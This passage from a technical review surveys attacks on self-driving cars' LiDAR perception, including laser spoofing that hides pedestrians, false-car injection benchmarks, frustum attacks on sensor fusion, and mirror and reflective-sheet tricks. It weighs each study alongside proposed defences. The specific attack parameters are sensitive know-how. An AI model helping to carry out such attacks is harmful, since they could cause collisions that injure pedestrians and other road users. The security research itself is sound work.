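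The AT128 result is harder to interpret. Beyond 50 m, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never found them with it. At 20 to 30 m, it missed the pedestrian 50% of the time under attack and 51% of the time without, so these figures show no added effect. In the last 10 m, it did better under attack than without, which the laser would not explain and which suggests that the close-range figures are unreliable. Sato and colleagues say the attack weakened at 20 m because their device sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so did not fire. They expect an attacker could fix this.

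### Could the car still stop?

Sato and colleagues use 20 m as the braking distance at 60 km/h, which leaves out the time needed to react. At 60 km/h a car moves at 16.7 m/s, so stopping in 20 m means braking at

16.7² / (2 × 20) = 6.9 m/s²

With one second to react, the car travels another 16.7 m before it brakes and needs 36.7 m in total. If the pedestrian were in its lane, the outcome would depend on where the car first detected them:

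| First detected at | Distance left when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 23.3 m | Stops 3.3 m short |
| 30 m | 13.3 m | Hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| 20 m | 3.3 m | Hits the pedestrian at 55 km/h |

An attack that hides the pedestrian until the car is 20 m away is therefore more than enough to cause a collision. Even if the car reacted in half a second, it would hit the pedestrian at 39 km/h.

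The attack on the AT128 could also cause a collision, even though it had no measurable effect at 20 to 30 m. Without an attack, the car would have detected the pedestrian from beyond 50 m and had plenty of time to slow down. Under attack, the detector never found the pedestrian beyond 40 m, and found them in only 13% of cases between 30 and 40 m. A simple tracker like the one published with Waymo's dataset needs a detection in roughly a quarter of scans to keep following an object, so it would probably not report the pedestrian until the car was within 30 m.

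### A false wall at 60 km/h

On the same road, Sato and colleagues tried to place a false wall in front of a car carrying a Velodyne VLP-32c. This older LiDAR fires in a fixed pattern, which the attack requires. The wall had to stay in one place on the road as the car approached, so its apparent distance from the car had to shrink with each scan.

At 60 km/h, the attack injected an average of 1,016 points over a sector about 10° wide when the wall was 20 to 30 m away. The average was lower at 50 to 60 m (248 points) and in the last 10 m (410 points). The nine-LiDAR study could not draw chosen shapes on the VLP-32c because false points on that sensor come in pairs, but a wall doesn't need fine detail.

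Sato and colleagues argue that a self-driving car would have to brake hard for such a wall, and that a false object needs to appear in only a few scans to be dangerous. Whether a few scans are enough depends on the software, since a tracker may wait for several detections before it reports an object. A person was driving, so the test could not measure how a computer would react.

### Two attacks on a car that drove itself

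Sato and colleagues also attacked a computer-controlled PIXKIT, a small development vehicle with a VLP-32c and the open-source driving software Autoware.ai. The software found obstacles by clustering neighbouring points, without a neural network.

For the removal attack, the researchers put an inflatable car the size of an SUV in the PIXKIT's path. Without an attack, the PIXKIT stopped 7 m before it. When they flooded the LiDAR with pulses, most of the inflatable car's points disappeared, and the PIXKIT drove into it. They limited the PIXKIT's speed to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site.

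For the injection attack, the researchers placed a false wall ahead of the PIXKIT as it drove at up to 15 km/h, the fastest the site allowed. The vehicle stopped before the wall and stayed there until the attack ended.

These runs show that a roadside laser can change what a self-driving vehicle does, but Sato and colleagues don't give a success rate. The vehicle relied on one first-generation LiDAR to find obstacles, unlike a robotaxi with several LiDARs, cameras and radars. The case for a fatal crash at 60 km/h combines two experiments, one with a fast car driven by a human and one with a self-driving car moving at walking pace.

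Their device aims only from side to side, so it needs a flat road and a LiDAR at a known height. It can follow only one LiDAR at a time, although they argue that an attacker could use several devices. The parts cost $2,300, and the laboratory equipment to run the device costs about $10,000 more, according to slides by Sato and colleagues. Before publishing, they warned five LiDAR suppliers and eight companies working on self-driving cars. One carmaker asked them to wait longer so it could investigate.

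### Detecting the attack and recovering the points

Besides timing randomisation, Sato and colleagues recommend making the fingerprint as strong as possible and having cars check whether the LiDAR is working properly. Rapid pulses leave a patch of random points that looks unlike an ordinary street, so software should be able to detect the attack even though it cannot detect the pedestrian.

The car then has to respond safely, which Sato and colleagues call an open problem. Their simplest suggestion is to slow down. A car that had already slowed to 30 km/h would need 13.3 m to stop, with the same braking and a one-second reaction, so it could avoid a pedestrian who became visible at 20 m. But an attacker could use the same response to hold up traffic.

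*From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the study, adds a method for detecting the attack. According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, the method looks for the rhythm of the pulses in the LiDAR's raw timing data. Like other detection methods, it can warn of the attack but cannot restore the pedestrian to the point cloud.

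Two projects from 2026 try to do that. The secure LiDAR chip strengthens the fingerprint by varying the relative brightness of the two pulses as well as the gap between them. Both pulses travel the same path and lose the same share of their light, so a real echo preserves the ratio of their brightness. An attacker's pulses usually won't match that ratio, even if they happen to match the gap.

In a test with a pedestrian at 40 m, the new fingerprint let 73% of the measurements survive the original rapid-pulse attack, compared with none without it. If other detectors resemble the Horizon's, which failed reliably only when 95% of the points were gone, the surviving measurements would be enough to find the pedestrian. But the chip did not yet check the fingerprints itself. Its designers scanned an indoor scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards.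 They did not test the newer attack that fires only at a chosen object.

The other project, PULSAR-Net, recovers the points from data that LiDARs normally discard. The real echo still reaches the receiver during an attack, but the electronics keep only the strongest peak. PULSAR-Net instead uses the full record of the incoming light. Many LiDARs also measure several directions at once, which helps it distinguish attack pulses from real echoes. The attacker's beam is wider than the LiDAR, so the same pulses appear in all of those measurements, while real echoes arrive at different times depending on what each beam hits. A neural network marks the attack pulses, removes them and picks the strongest remaining peak.

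Its designers worked with a LiDAR manufacturer on a sensor that outputs this extra data. A detector found 92% of the vehicles that the attack had hidden when the sensor was stationary, and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h. These results are much better than those from filtering the finished point cloud, but they are for vehicles, which return many more points than a pedestrian at the same distance. The program processed about 32 scans a second on a powerful graphics card, which is fast enough for driving if the car has enough spare computing power.

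### Rain

Capraru, Lupu and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* that a LiDAR's light crosses the rain twice, out to an object and back, while an attacker's light crosses it once. If the rain lets through half the light between the LiDAR and a pedestrian, the echo keeps a quarter of its strength, while light from an attacker at the same distance keeps half.

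Capraru and colleagues nevertheless calculate that heavy rain greatly shortens an attacker's range, to as little as 6 m in their worst case. Their formula seems to underestimate this range because it applies round-trip loss to the attacker's light, which travels only one way.

Wet roads also weaken some defences. Water reflects the laser away from the LiDAR like a mirror, and in heavy rain more than 90% of the points on the road beyond 12 m can disappear. CARLO and similar methods use these points to check whether an object blocks the view behind it. Without them, the methods can't distinguish a real shadow from a gap caused by water. Rain also makes the number of points on an object change from scan to scan, so a program that looks for sudden changes has to tolerate more of them or raise false alarms.

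Capraru and colleagues' simulations only partly support their conclusion that attackers need fewer false points in rain. The attack used 20 points in both heavy rain and clear weather to make PointPillars report a false car 10 to 20 m away. Beyond 20 m, it sometimes succeeded with as few as two. But in heavy rain with a VLP-16, it succeeded only 20% of the time at that distance, and the detector was just as poor at finding real cars.

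Those simulations cover false cars. The group is still working on hiding real objects in rain, and Sato and colleagues report no tests in wet weather. A pedestrian in heavy rain returns fewer and weaker echoes, which should make hiding the pedestrian easier, but the attacker must also find and follow the LiDAR's light through the same rain. No road test has measured which effect is larger.

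## Nine object detectors tested against simulated spoofing

Researchers have tested most attacks on early detectors such as PointPillars, usually one scan at a time. Newer detectors find more objects, and several combine scans, which could either dilute false data or make it last longer. *ATLAS*, which Zhang, Panse and colleagues released in June 2026, tests nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026 against the same set of simulated attacks. The recordings come from Waymo's cars, but Waymo's own detector is not among the nine.

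### How ATLAS simulates an attack

The benchmark starts with 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. It contains twelve attacked versions of these drives, which total more than 460,000 point clouds. Six versions add a false car and six hide a real one.

The program makes a false car by copying the points that Waymo's LiDAR recorded on a real vehicle and inserting them 15 to 20 m ahead of the robotaxi, up to 3 m to either side. It then removes any points that nearer ones would hide in a real scan. The smallest copies have 100 to 200 points and the largest 500 to 1,000. The back of a real car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high at 17 m fills about 45 columns and 16 rows of this LiDAR's grid, or 720 points. The largest copies are therefore complete cars, while most rays pass through the smallest ones.

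In three versions, the false car keeps its position relative to the robotaxi, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the other three, it stays at one spot on the road like a parked car, and the distances above apply to the last scan of the attack.

To hide a car, the program follows a real vehicle and deletes points from a sector 16° high and between 10° and 60° wide, centred on the vehicle. It deletes 97% of the points in a 10° sector, 100% in a 20° sector and 90% in a 60° sector, based on the hardware tests in the previous section. The program also skips some scans, because the real device sometimes failed to fire.

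Blocks of 32 clean scans alternate with blocks of 32 attacked scans, so each attack lasts 3.2 seconds. That is long enough to fill the memory of every detector tested, and the clean block that follows shows how quickly the detector recovers.

ATLAS measures what a detector would do if an attack on the sensor worked. Nobody has shown that a laser can carry out these attacks on Waymo's LiDAR. Attackers have injected complete false cars mainly into the VLP-16's point clouds, and the simulated deletion rates match those for Hesai's AT128.

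### What counts as a success

An injection succeeds if the detector draws a box that overlaps the false car by at least 0.7, the usual threshold for vehicles. A removal succeeds if no box overlaps the real car by that much.

This is a strict test. If two equal boxes are shifted lengthwise by a share x of their length, their overlap is

(1 − x) / (1 + x)

which falls below 0.7 when x exceeds 0.176. For a car 4.5 m long, that is about 80 cm. Suppose a detector reports a false car but places it 1 m too far forward. The robotaxi would still brake, yet ATLAS counts the attack as a failure. If the detector makes the same error with a real car, ATLAS counts the car as hidden, although the robotaxi would probably still avoid it. As estimates of danger, the injection figures are therefore likely to be too low and the removal figures too high.

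### More scans, more false cars and fewer missed ones

The table shows the results for the largest false cars, fixed in place on the road, and for two widths of removal sector. The ordinary score is the average precision without an attack, averaged over object types.

| Detector | Scans used | Ordinary score | False cars accepted | Real cars missed, 20° | Real cars missed, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
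| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Zhang, Panse and colleagues conclude that stronger detectors withstand removal better but accept more false cars. In this table, the number of scans a detector uses seems to matter more than its strength. DSVT has a much higher ordinary score than CenterPoint-4f but, like the other single-scan detectors, it accepts fewer false cars and misses more real ones. Strength does make a difference when the false car moves along with the robotaxi. In that test, CenterPoint accepted 10% and DSVT 28%.

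The detectors are vulnerable partly because they recognise cars well. The false cars are copies of real ones, with the right number of points and the right gaps, so even a perfect detector would detect them all as cars if it relied only on shape.

Ignoring low-confidence detections would not solve the problem, since for most detectors at least a fifth of the accepted false cars scored above 0.7. The simple tracker published with Waymo's dataset keeps following an object with that score if the detector finds it in more than 30% of scans. MSF-8f accepts 54% of the false cars, but Zhang, Panse and colleagues don't say whether it finds each one in about half of the scans or finds about half of them in every scan.

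The widest removal sector is the mildest attack. A 20° sector removes all of the car's points, and almost every detector misses the car almost every time. A 60° sector leaves a tenth of the points, which is enough for PTT to find half of the cars. The scores of the cars it finds typically drop by 0.59, so a car that would normally score 0.9 scores about 0.3. The same tracker would need to see that car in half of all scans to keep following it, and PTT is right at that limit.

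The removal figures include cars that the detector would have missed anyway. Zhang, Panse and colleagues divide the number of missed targets by the number of attacked targets, so a car that CenterPoint never detects counts as hidden. Their plots over time start at zero misses just before the attack, but the researchers don't say whether they counted any targets in those clean scans, so the zero may not show that ordinary misses are rare. In the first clean scan after a 40° attack, CenterPoint-4f still misses about 15% of targets and PTT about 10%. Some of those misses are after-effects of the attack, so ordinary misses are probably a small part of the total.

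A real attacker might also choose which points to remove, whereas ATLAS deletes them at random within the sector. You and colleagues found that PointPillars relies mostly on one corner of a car and that SECOND, another early detector, relies mostly on an L-shape along two edges, so removing those parts first hides a car sooner.

### How long a detector remembers

Combining scans helps against removal only briefly. When a 40° attack begins, CenterPoint-4f misses about 47% of targets in the first attacked scan, while its other three scans are still clean. By the fourth attacked scan, it misses about 90%.

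Recovery is faster. Misses drop to 15% with the first clean scan, although three of the four scans in memory were attacked. PTT's misses drop from about 85% to 10% with 31 attacked scans in its history. All the detectors that combine scans rely mainly on the newest one and use the older ones to refine the result.

A short laser burst has little lasting effect on the detector, so an attacker has to keep firing at the sensor. The tracker that runs after the detector has a separate memory, which ATLAS does not include.

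### Do pasted cars in the training data explain it?

Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training method makes detectors accept false cars. According to *Real3D-Aug* (2022), the method first appeared with SECOND. It stores the points of labelled objects in a library and pastes random ones into other scenes, leaving out any that would collide with something. It doesn't check whether the sensor could have seen the object there, so a pasted car may appear in full behind a wall. This gives the detector more cars to learn from, but it also trains the detector to report cars that don't fit the rest of the scan, and an injection attack creates the same kind of scene.

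The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Zhang, Panse and colleagues added a module to PHiM that predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied and filters out data that doesn't fit. PHiM then accepted more false cars in five of six settings, by 2.4 percentage points on average across all six. They argue that the training method is the likely cause, because the module works within a single scan and so errors could not have built up over time.

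But they did not test the idea directly by training a detector without pasted cars and attacking it. The module also raised PHiM's ordinary score from 49.0 to 54.3 (both versions trained on a twentieth of the data), and a better detector may simply find more cars, real or copied. If all nine detectors trained on pasted cars, the method can't explain why MSF-8f accepts more false cars than CenterPoint.

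*Real-Aug* (2023) offers some support from outside security research. Pasting objects only in realistic places and directions led to fewer false detections in ordinary scenes. Nobody seems to have tried this against spoofing, although the experiment would be easy to run.

### Cameras as a second opinion

LoGoNet, the one detector in ATLAS that fuses camera images with LiDAR data, accepted 37% of the false cars, even though none of them appeared in the images. That is no better than the detectors that use a single LiDAR scan. It did slightly better than they did against the 60° removal attack, missing 68% of cars compared with 71 to 77%, although the cars hidden from the LiDAR were still in its camera images.

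LoGoNet uses the images to add detail to the LiDAR data but does not check whether the two agree. Other designs rely more on the camera. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested four fusion detectors with false cars of up to 200 points. Three of them generally accepted less than 5% of the false cars. Two of these three, Frustum-PointNet and Frustum-ConvNet, first look for objects in the camera image and then search the LiDAR data only in those directions, so a false car on an empty road never becomes a candidate. The fourth, EPNET, accepted more, but nearly 40% of its detections are false even without an attack.

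ATLAS's false cars have more points, which makes the comparison with LoGoNet uneven. But LoGoNet accepted 20% of the stationary false cars with 100 to 200 points, so the type of fusion probably matters.

### False points in line with a real car

Hallyburton and colleagues then found a way to add false points that checking against a camera image doesn't expose. A single camera shows an object's direction but doesn't measure its distance. If an attacker places false points directly behind or in front of a real car, they fall inside the car's outline in the image and appear to match it. The researchers named this the frustum attack because the points lie within a frustum, a section of a pyramid whose tip is at the camera.

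In one example, a real car 25 m away returned 238 points. Twenty false points, scattered at random 7 m behind it, made Frustum-PointNet report the car at the false position instead of the real one. The car's size in the image could have revealed the attack, since a car 1.8 m wide at 25 m looks as wide as one 2.3 m wide at 32 m, but the detector evidently didn't rule out the larger distance on that basis.

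They simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven detectors, three of which used LiDAR alone. They varied the number of points from 2 to 200 and the position from 10 m in front of the real car to 30 m behind it. For nearly every car 15 to 40 m away, at least one combination produced a false detection. For a car 35 m away, some combination also made the detector miss the real car about half the time, except with EPNET. Unlike ATLAS, this study left out cars that the detector missed without an attack.

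These figures describe the best case for an attacker, who would not know in advance which combination works. They can't be compared directly with the 5% for ordinary false cars. The attacker doesn't need much precision, since random points that varied by 10 cm along the line of sight and 50 cm from side to side worked about as well as points copied from a car. Later researchers achieved about the same 10 cm precision on the VLP-16, but they estimated errors of 1.5 m or more for LiDARs with timing randomisation, so those sensors should be harder to attack this way.

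The defences available at the time did little. CARLO, which looks for rays passing through a detected object, let through 92 to 100% of the successful attacks, because few rays pass through a false object that has a real car in line with it. Shadow-Catcher checks for the empty area that a solid object leaves behind it in the scan. With the four fusion detectors, it let through 58 to 91% of the attacks and also rejected 64 to 97% of real objects. (Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild it themselves, and their version performed worse than its inventors had reported.)

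#### From a false position to a wrong decision

Because trackers discard most brief errors, Hallyburton and colleagues also tried moving the false points gradually. In a simulated junction scene, they placed ten clusters over two seconds behind a car 35 m away, each closer than the one before. The tracker accepted eight of the ten and predicted a collision in just over a second.

A second scene used motorway traffic at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Over one second, five clusters of 60 points, each farther away than the last, made the car ahead seem to accelerate. A cruise control that follows the car ahead would speed up, even though that car's speed hadn't changed.

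They also ran altered recordings through Baidu's Apollo software, which detects objects separately in the camera and LiDAR data before combining the results. Apollo reported a false object in front of a real car and ordered an emergency stop. They replayed its commands in a simulator, where the robotaxi stopped in the middle of its lane.

The physical test was more limited. The researchers put the laser behind a car and aimed it over the roof at a VLP-16 LiDAR. The false points moved smoothly away from the car and back towards it. ATLAS would have discarded any false points behind the car, but a strong enough false echo can replace the real one. Neither the LiDAR nor the laser moved during the test, whereas a real attacker would have to keep the laser aimed at a moving target. This would be easiest from a vehicle in the same lane, which is already in line with the target and the car between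 them.

### False data for both sensors

An attacker could also try to deceive the camera. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) pasted an image of a car or pedestrian into camera pictures and matching points into the LiDAR data. The software reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). Khan and Hasan imagine an infrared projector and a LiDAR spoofer working together, but they built neither.

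The result is weak evidence about fusion, because the object detector was PointPillars, which in its usual form needs no camera, and Khan and Hasan didn't repeat the test without the false image. The LiDAR points alone might have been enough. A later section covers solid objects that fool both sensors at once, so an attacker doesn't have to synchronise two devices.

Attacks on the camera alone can also defeat fusion. In *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2024), printable patches designed for particular fusion models cut average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. But *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) reports that camera-only attacks had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors, and that the LiDAR was the critical sensor. The results may differ because of how much each attacker knew about the model.

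The same problem arises without LiDAR. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the tested models relied heavily on the camera, so altered images did much more damage than altered radar data.

### When fusion depends on the LiDAR

Fusion can fail completely when an attack removes points. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Poster*, simulated such an attack during a drive towards a parked car, using the open-source driving software Autoware Universe. With LiDAR alone, the vehicle hit the parked car in all five runs. Adding a camera made no difference in either of the two versions they tried, even though the camera detected the car.

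Autoware lost the camera's detection because it processes the LiDAR points first. It groups them into clusters, projects each cluster onto the camera image, and labels a cluster as an object if it overlaps a camera detection enough. Without LiDAR points, there is no cluster to label. Five identical runs are a small test, but this explanation doesn't depend on the number of runs.

In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues list "LiDAR dominates sensor fusion" as a condition for a removal attack to end in a collision. Autoware met this condition. A system that brakes on a camera detection alone would not meet it, but it would also brake for false images.

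### Defences from 2025 and 2026

A second LiDAR can fill the gap that an attack leaves in the first one's point cloud. Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (2025), using simulated cars with one, two or three LiDARs whose views overlapped. They attacked one LiDAR and merged the points from all of them, as Autoware does. They counted only objects that the detector found without an attack.

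| Attack on a vehicle | Reduction in success with two LiDARs | With three |
|---|---|---|
| Moving up to 400 of its points | about 75% | about 83% |
| Removing a 40° sector | about 65% | about 83% |

For pedestrians, the removal attack succeeded 55% less often with two LiDARs and 75% less often with three. Those figures are weaker evidence because the detector was already poor at finding the simulated pedestrians.

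Merging the point clouds is a cheap defence for a robotaxi that already has several LiDARs. But Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker with a laser for each sensor, or with one beam wide enough to reach two. Merging also does nothing against false cars, because points injected into one LiDAR end up in the combined data. To catch false cars, the software would have to compare the sensors' point clouds before merging them.

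The memory module in ATLAS works better against removal than against injection. It reduced PHiM's misses from 86.8% to 82.3% with a 60° sector, but made almost no difference with a 20° sector. Zhang, Panse and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to the module.

*Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that recognises laser interference in camera images with over 90% accuracy on a small computer. The attacks used fixed patterns, so an attacker who varied the pattern might evade detection more often. The program could warn a fusion system not to rely on the camera, but it doesn't check the LiDAR.

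Two cameras with overlapping views can measure distance, which would expose the frustum attack. If they are 50 cm apart and have a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car at 25 m has a disparity of 40 pixels and one at 32 m has 31, a difference that good matching software would detect. Hallyburton told Inside Autonomous Vehicles that stereo cameras are more likely to be a reliable check, but that nobody had software validated well enough to decide whether the two sensors agree, or what to do if they don't.

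*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) proposes a monitor that flags disagreements between LiDAR and other sensors, but deciding how to respond to a disagreement may be harder than detecting it. The paper warns that a simple version of the monitor could be dangerous at night, when a camera may miss a real obstacle that the LiDAR measures correctly. The monitor would then discard the obstacle as false.

A more gradual approach is to give each data source a trust level and adjust it over time. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) do this for networks of vehicles and roadside sensors. Their software calculates what each source should be able to detect, lowers the trust level of any source that repeatedly contradicts the others, and gives its data less weight. They have tested it only in simulation, and it needs sensors with overlapping views of the road.

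## Objects, mirrors and tape that distort a LiDAR scan

Laser and radio attacks send false signals to a LiDAR. A mirror, an oddly shaped object or a piece of tape can cause similar errors without sending any. The LiDAR receives its own light and times it correctly, but the attacker has changed where the light goes or what it hits. These attacks, which researchers call passive, need no electronics. Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting do not stop them, because every pulse is genuine.

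### How a flat mirror copies an object

Suppose a mirror 6 m ahead of a LiDAR reflects the LiDAR's beam sideways to a wall 4 m from the mirror. The light returns along the same path, so the LiDAR measures 6 + 4 = 10 m. It fired the beam straight ahead, so it places the point 10 m straight ahead, 4 m behind the mirror.

The same happens on every ray that goes by way of the mirror to the wall, and together the points form a mirror-image copy of it. If q is a real point, m a point on the mirror and n a direction of length 1 at right angles to the mirror, then Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, give the position of the copy as

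q′ = q − 2((q − m)·n)n

In other words, the copy lies as far behind the mirror as the real point lies in front of it.

The mirror also blocks the view of whatever is behind it, so a copy of the reflected scene replaces the points from those surfaces. If the mirror reflects only sky, no light comes back and the scan has a gap there.

An upright mirror on a level road is especially misleading because the road appears to continue behind it in the point cloud. If a beam from a LiDAR 2.2 m above the ground strikes the mirror 4 m away, at a height of 40 cm, the reflected beam continues downwards and hits the road 0.9 m in front of the mirror. The LiDAR places that point at road height, 0.9 m behind the mirror.

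### Outdoor tests with mirrors

*Seeing is Deceiving*, by Selma Yahia, Ildi Alla and colleagues, tested both effects in a car park in dry weather, using about $60 worth of mirrors. The test car had a 128-beam Ouster LiDAR on its roof.

To hide an object, the researchers put a mirror between the parked test car and a traffic cone 4 m in front of it. The cone's points disappeared at all four mirror angles they tried, from 0° to 45°, and the driving software marked the spot as free space. But the car did not drive towards the cone in these tests. If it had, the mirror would have had to stay between the LiDAR and the cone, and a mirror in the lane would itself be an obstacle.

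To create a false object, researchers set up two, four or six mirror tiles at the corner of a junction, covering 0.18 to about 0.6 m² in total. They then drove towards the mirrors at 8 km/h, starting 20 m away. False points appeared in every trial.

Larger mirrors produced many more points. With the mirror tilted 30° from the car's forward direction, the peak count rose from 25 points with two tiles to more than 400 with six. Mirror size did not noticeably affect where the false object appeared.

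The angle mainly determined when the false points appeared. Yahia and colleagues fitted a formula to the range of distances at which the LiDAR recorded them. The table gives the formula's result for six tiles and what the car did when driving itself.

| Mirror angle | Distance to mirror when false points appear | Response of the self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.1–4.1 m | Sudden stop late in the turn |
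| 45° | 3.2–6.2 m | Stop early in the turn |
| 60° | 5.3–8.3 m | Stop before the turn |

The car, a Kia Soul, ran Autoware with the CenterPoint object detector. With two tiles, the software reported an unknown object, which it still treated as an obstacle. With four tiles, it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six, 74%.

This is stronger evidence than most attacks on LiDAR have, because a real self-driving car stopped for an object that wasn't there. However, Yahia and colleagues say only that it stopped "in every successful attack" and don't give the number of attempts. The car also moved slowly in the tests. Each range in the table is about 3 m long, which a car covers in 1.4 seconds at 8 km/h, enough time for about 14 scans. At 20 km/h it would get about five scans, and at 50 km/h only two. Unless the attacker can find a position that keeps the reflection in view for longer,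 a small mirror therefore suits slow turns, where an unnecessary stop is least dangerous.

A fixed mirror that reflects a parked car produces a stationary copy, but if it reflects an approaching robotaxi, the copy moves at the robotaxi's speed. When the mirror faces the robotaxi squarely, the gap between the robotaxi and its copy closes at twice that speed, as it would with an oncoming car at the same speed.

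### The simulated crash

The collision in the study happened only in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car braked from over 25 km/h to a stop in about a second, and the car behind hit it. This happened with all three mirror arrangements in the researchers' summary of results.

One of those arrangements used the smallest mirror at 30° and produced about 200 false points. The real mirror of that size and angle never produced more than 25, so the simulation overstated the number about eightfold. In another arrangement, 25 points were enough to cause the crash, so 25 might have been enough here too. The simulation created these points by scattering them around a position calculated from the outdoor measurements, not by tracing reflected light.

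The formula for that position is also flawed, because it makes the sideways offset proportional to tan(2θ), where θ is the mirror angle. At 45°, this would put the false object infinitely far to the side, yet the real car stopped with the mirror at that angle. The basic geometry of reflection isn't in doubt, but the fitted formulas are not a reliable guide to other roads and mirrors.

### Recognising a reflection

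Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera as a defence. It showed the mirror as a cool rectangle on warm asphalt, and no separate heat source where the LiDAR had placed the false car. Hot weather reduces the thermal contrast, dirt or rain can cover the lens, and a small or distant mirror may be hard to detect.

They also suggested training a neural network to recognise returns from mirror-like surfaces. This could help find the mirror, but the false car's points come from light that an ordinary surface scattered. The mirror only dims that light. If it reflects 90% of the light each time, two reflections leave 0.9² = 81%.

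The most developed defence is MirrorGuard, a program by a team that includes three of the researchers behind the original attack. It first removes the ground, groups the remaining points and looks for large flat surfaces that might be mirrors. For each point p beyond such a surface, it then calculates how far along the ray the surface lies:

λ = (m·n) / (p·n)

In the example with the wall, λ is 6/10 = 0.6. A value between 0 and 1 means the ray crosses the plane of the mirror before reaching the point. If it crosses within the mirror's edges, the light cannot have gone straight through, so the point must be a reflection. MirrorGuard also checks that the suspected object is darker than its surroundings and waits for confirmation over several scans before deleting the points.

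On nine recordings of the original attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the false car's points. Of the points it removed, 98.30% were reflections. It left 99.99% of the 22.9 million other points untouched. It took an average of 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for ten scans a second. In the CARLA simulator, a car running Autoware with MirrorGuard no longer stopped for the original attack's reflections.

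MirrorGuard works only if the mirror is brighter than its surroundings and large enough to be detected as a flat surface, and if the reflection stays in view over several scans. Bouferroum and colleagues did not design it for curved or moving mirrors, bad weather or mirrors that hide objects. If a mirror hides a cone, deleting the reflected road points would not reveal the cone, although detecting the mirror could still serve as a warning.

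### A mirror sheet that looks like a car's shadow

A mirror lying flat on the road reflects the LiDAR's light forwards, away from the sensor. This leaves a gap in the scan where the road points should be, much like the gap behind a parked car that blocks the light. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible but Detected* that some detectors report a car when given only the gap.

This happens because the people who labelled KITTI, an older public driving dataset, marked cars even when other objects hid them from the LiDAR. Of its 28,242 labelled cars, 332 have no points and about a tenth have ten or fewer. A detector trained on these examples can learn to associate a gap of the right shape with a car.

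Kobayashi and colleagues used a simulator to find the best shape for the sheet at distances from 7 to 17 m. This shape was roughly rectangular and about as long as a large car. They then put a real sheet on a road and used a stationary LiDAR to record 50 scans at each of five distances. The table shows how often two detectors reported a false car.

| Distance to sheet | PointPillars | SECOND-IoU |
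|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0% | 0% |
| 10 m | 100% | 98% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% |
| 20 m | 0% | 12% |
| 25 m | 0% | 0% |

The simulation had predicted a much wider range, with almost certain success from 11 to 21 m for PointPillars and from 8 to 23 m for SECOND-IoU. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in real measurements. A car at 50 km/h takes about 0.4 seconds to get from 15 m to 10 m, so even PointPillars would report the false car in only about four scans if the attack worked throughout that stretch. The researchers also counted any detection with a confidence of at least 0.1, but the simple tracker published with Waymo's dataset ignores boxes below 0.2. No self-driving car approached the sheet, so we don't know whether one would brake.

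At distances up to 14 m, the sheet removed an average of 96.5 to 99.8% of the road points on five LiDAR models, including the RoboSense M1, which scans with a moving mirror. Infrared-absorbing cloth did nearly as well on the old VLP-16 but removed less than 10% of the points at most distances on three of the other models. Attackers can also use such materials to hide landmarks that a robot needs to find its position.

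Whether the gap becomes a false car depends on the detector. PointRCNN, which analyses individual points instead of dividing the scene into cells, never reported one in the simulation. PointPillars was also not fooled when trained on nuScenes or Lyft, whose labels cover only objects with LiDAR points. The nine-LiDAR study found almost the reverse for scattered laser points. The version trained on nuScenes always reported a car, and the one trained on KITTI was much harder to fool. Changing the training data to prevent one kind of false car may therefore make the other more likely.

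Kobayashi and colleagues propose a defence called BBValidator, which rejects a detected car if its bounding box contains too few points. It ignores the lowest few centimetres of the box so that road points don't count. With suitable settings, it rejected the false car in all 111 test scans and changed PointPillars' average precision on KITTI by less than 0.02. An attacker who knew about the filter might get around it by leaving small objects on the sheet to add points.

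Adding a camera did not help in their fusion test, because the combined system reported an object if either sensor detected one. It therefore kept the LiDAR's false detection even though the camera correctly detected nothing. With BBValidator added, a high threshold sometimes made the LiDAR detector miss a real car. The same rule then helped, because the camera still detected the car.

Road conditions would limit the attack as well. Raindrops on the sheet scatter light back to the sensor, passing vehicles can bend the sheet, and strong wind can blow it away. From a distance, though, the sheet looks like a puddle, so people might leave it there.

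### Shaping an object so that a detector misses it

Mirrors change the path of the light, but an attacker can also use an ordinary surface with an unusual shape. The attacker has to be able to build the object, so moving points in a file isn't enough. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, from 2019, describes LiDAR-Adv, a method for designing such objects. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, by Tu and colleagues, extended the idea in 2020 to an object that hides the car carrying it.

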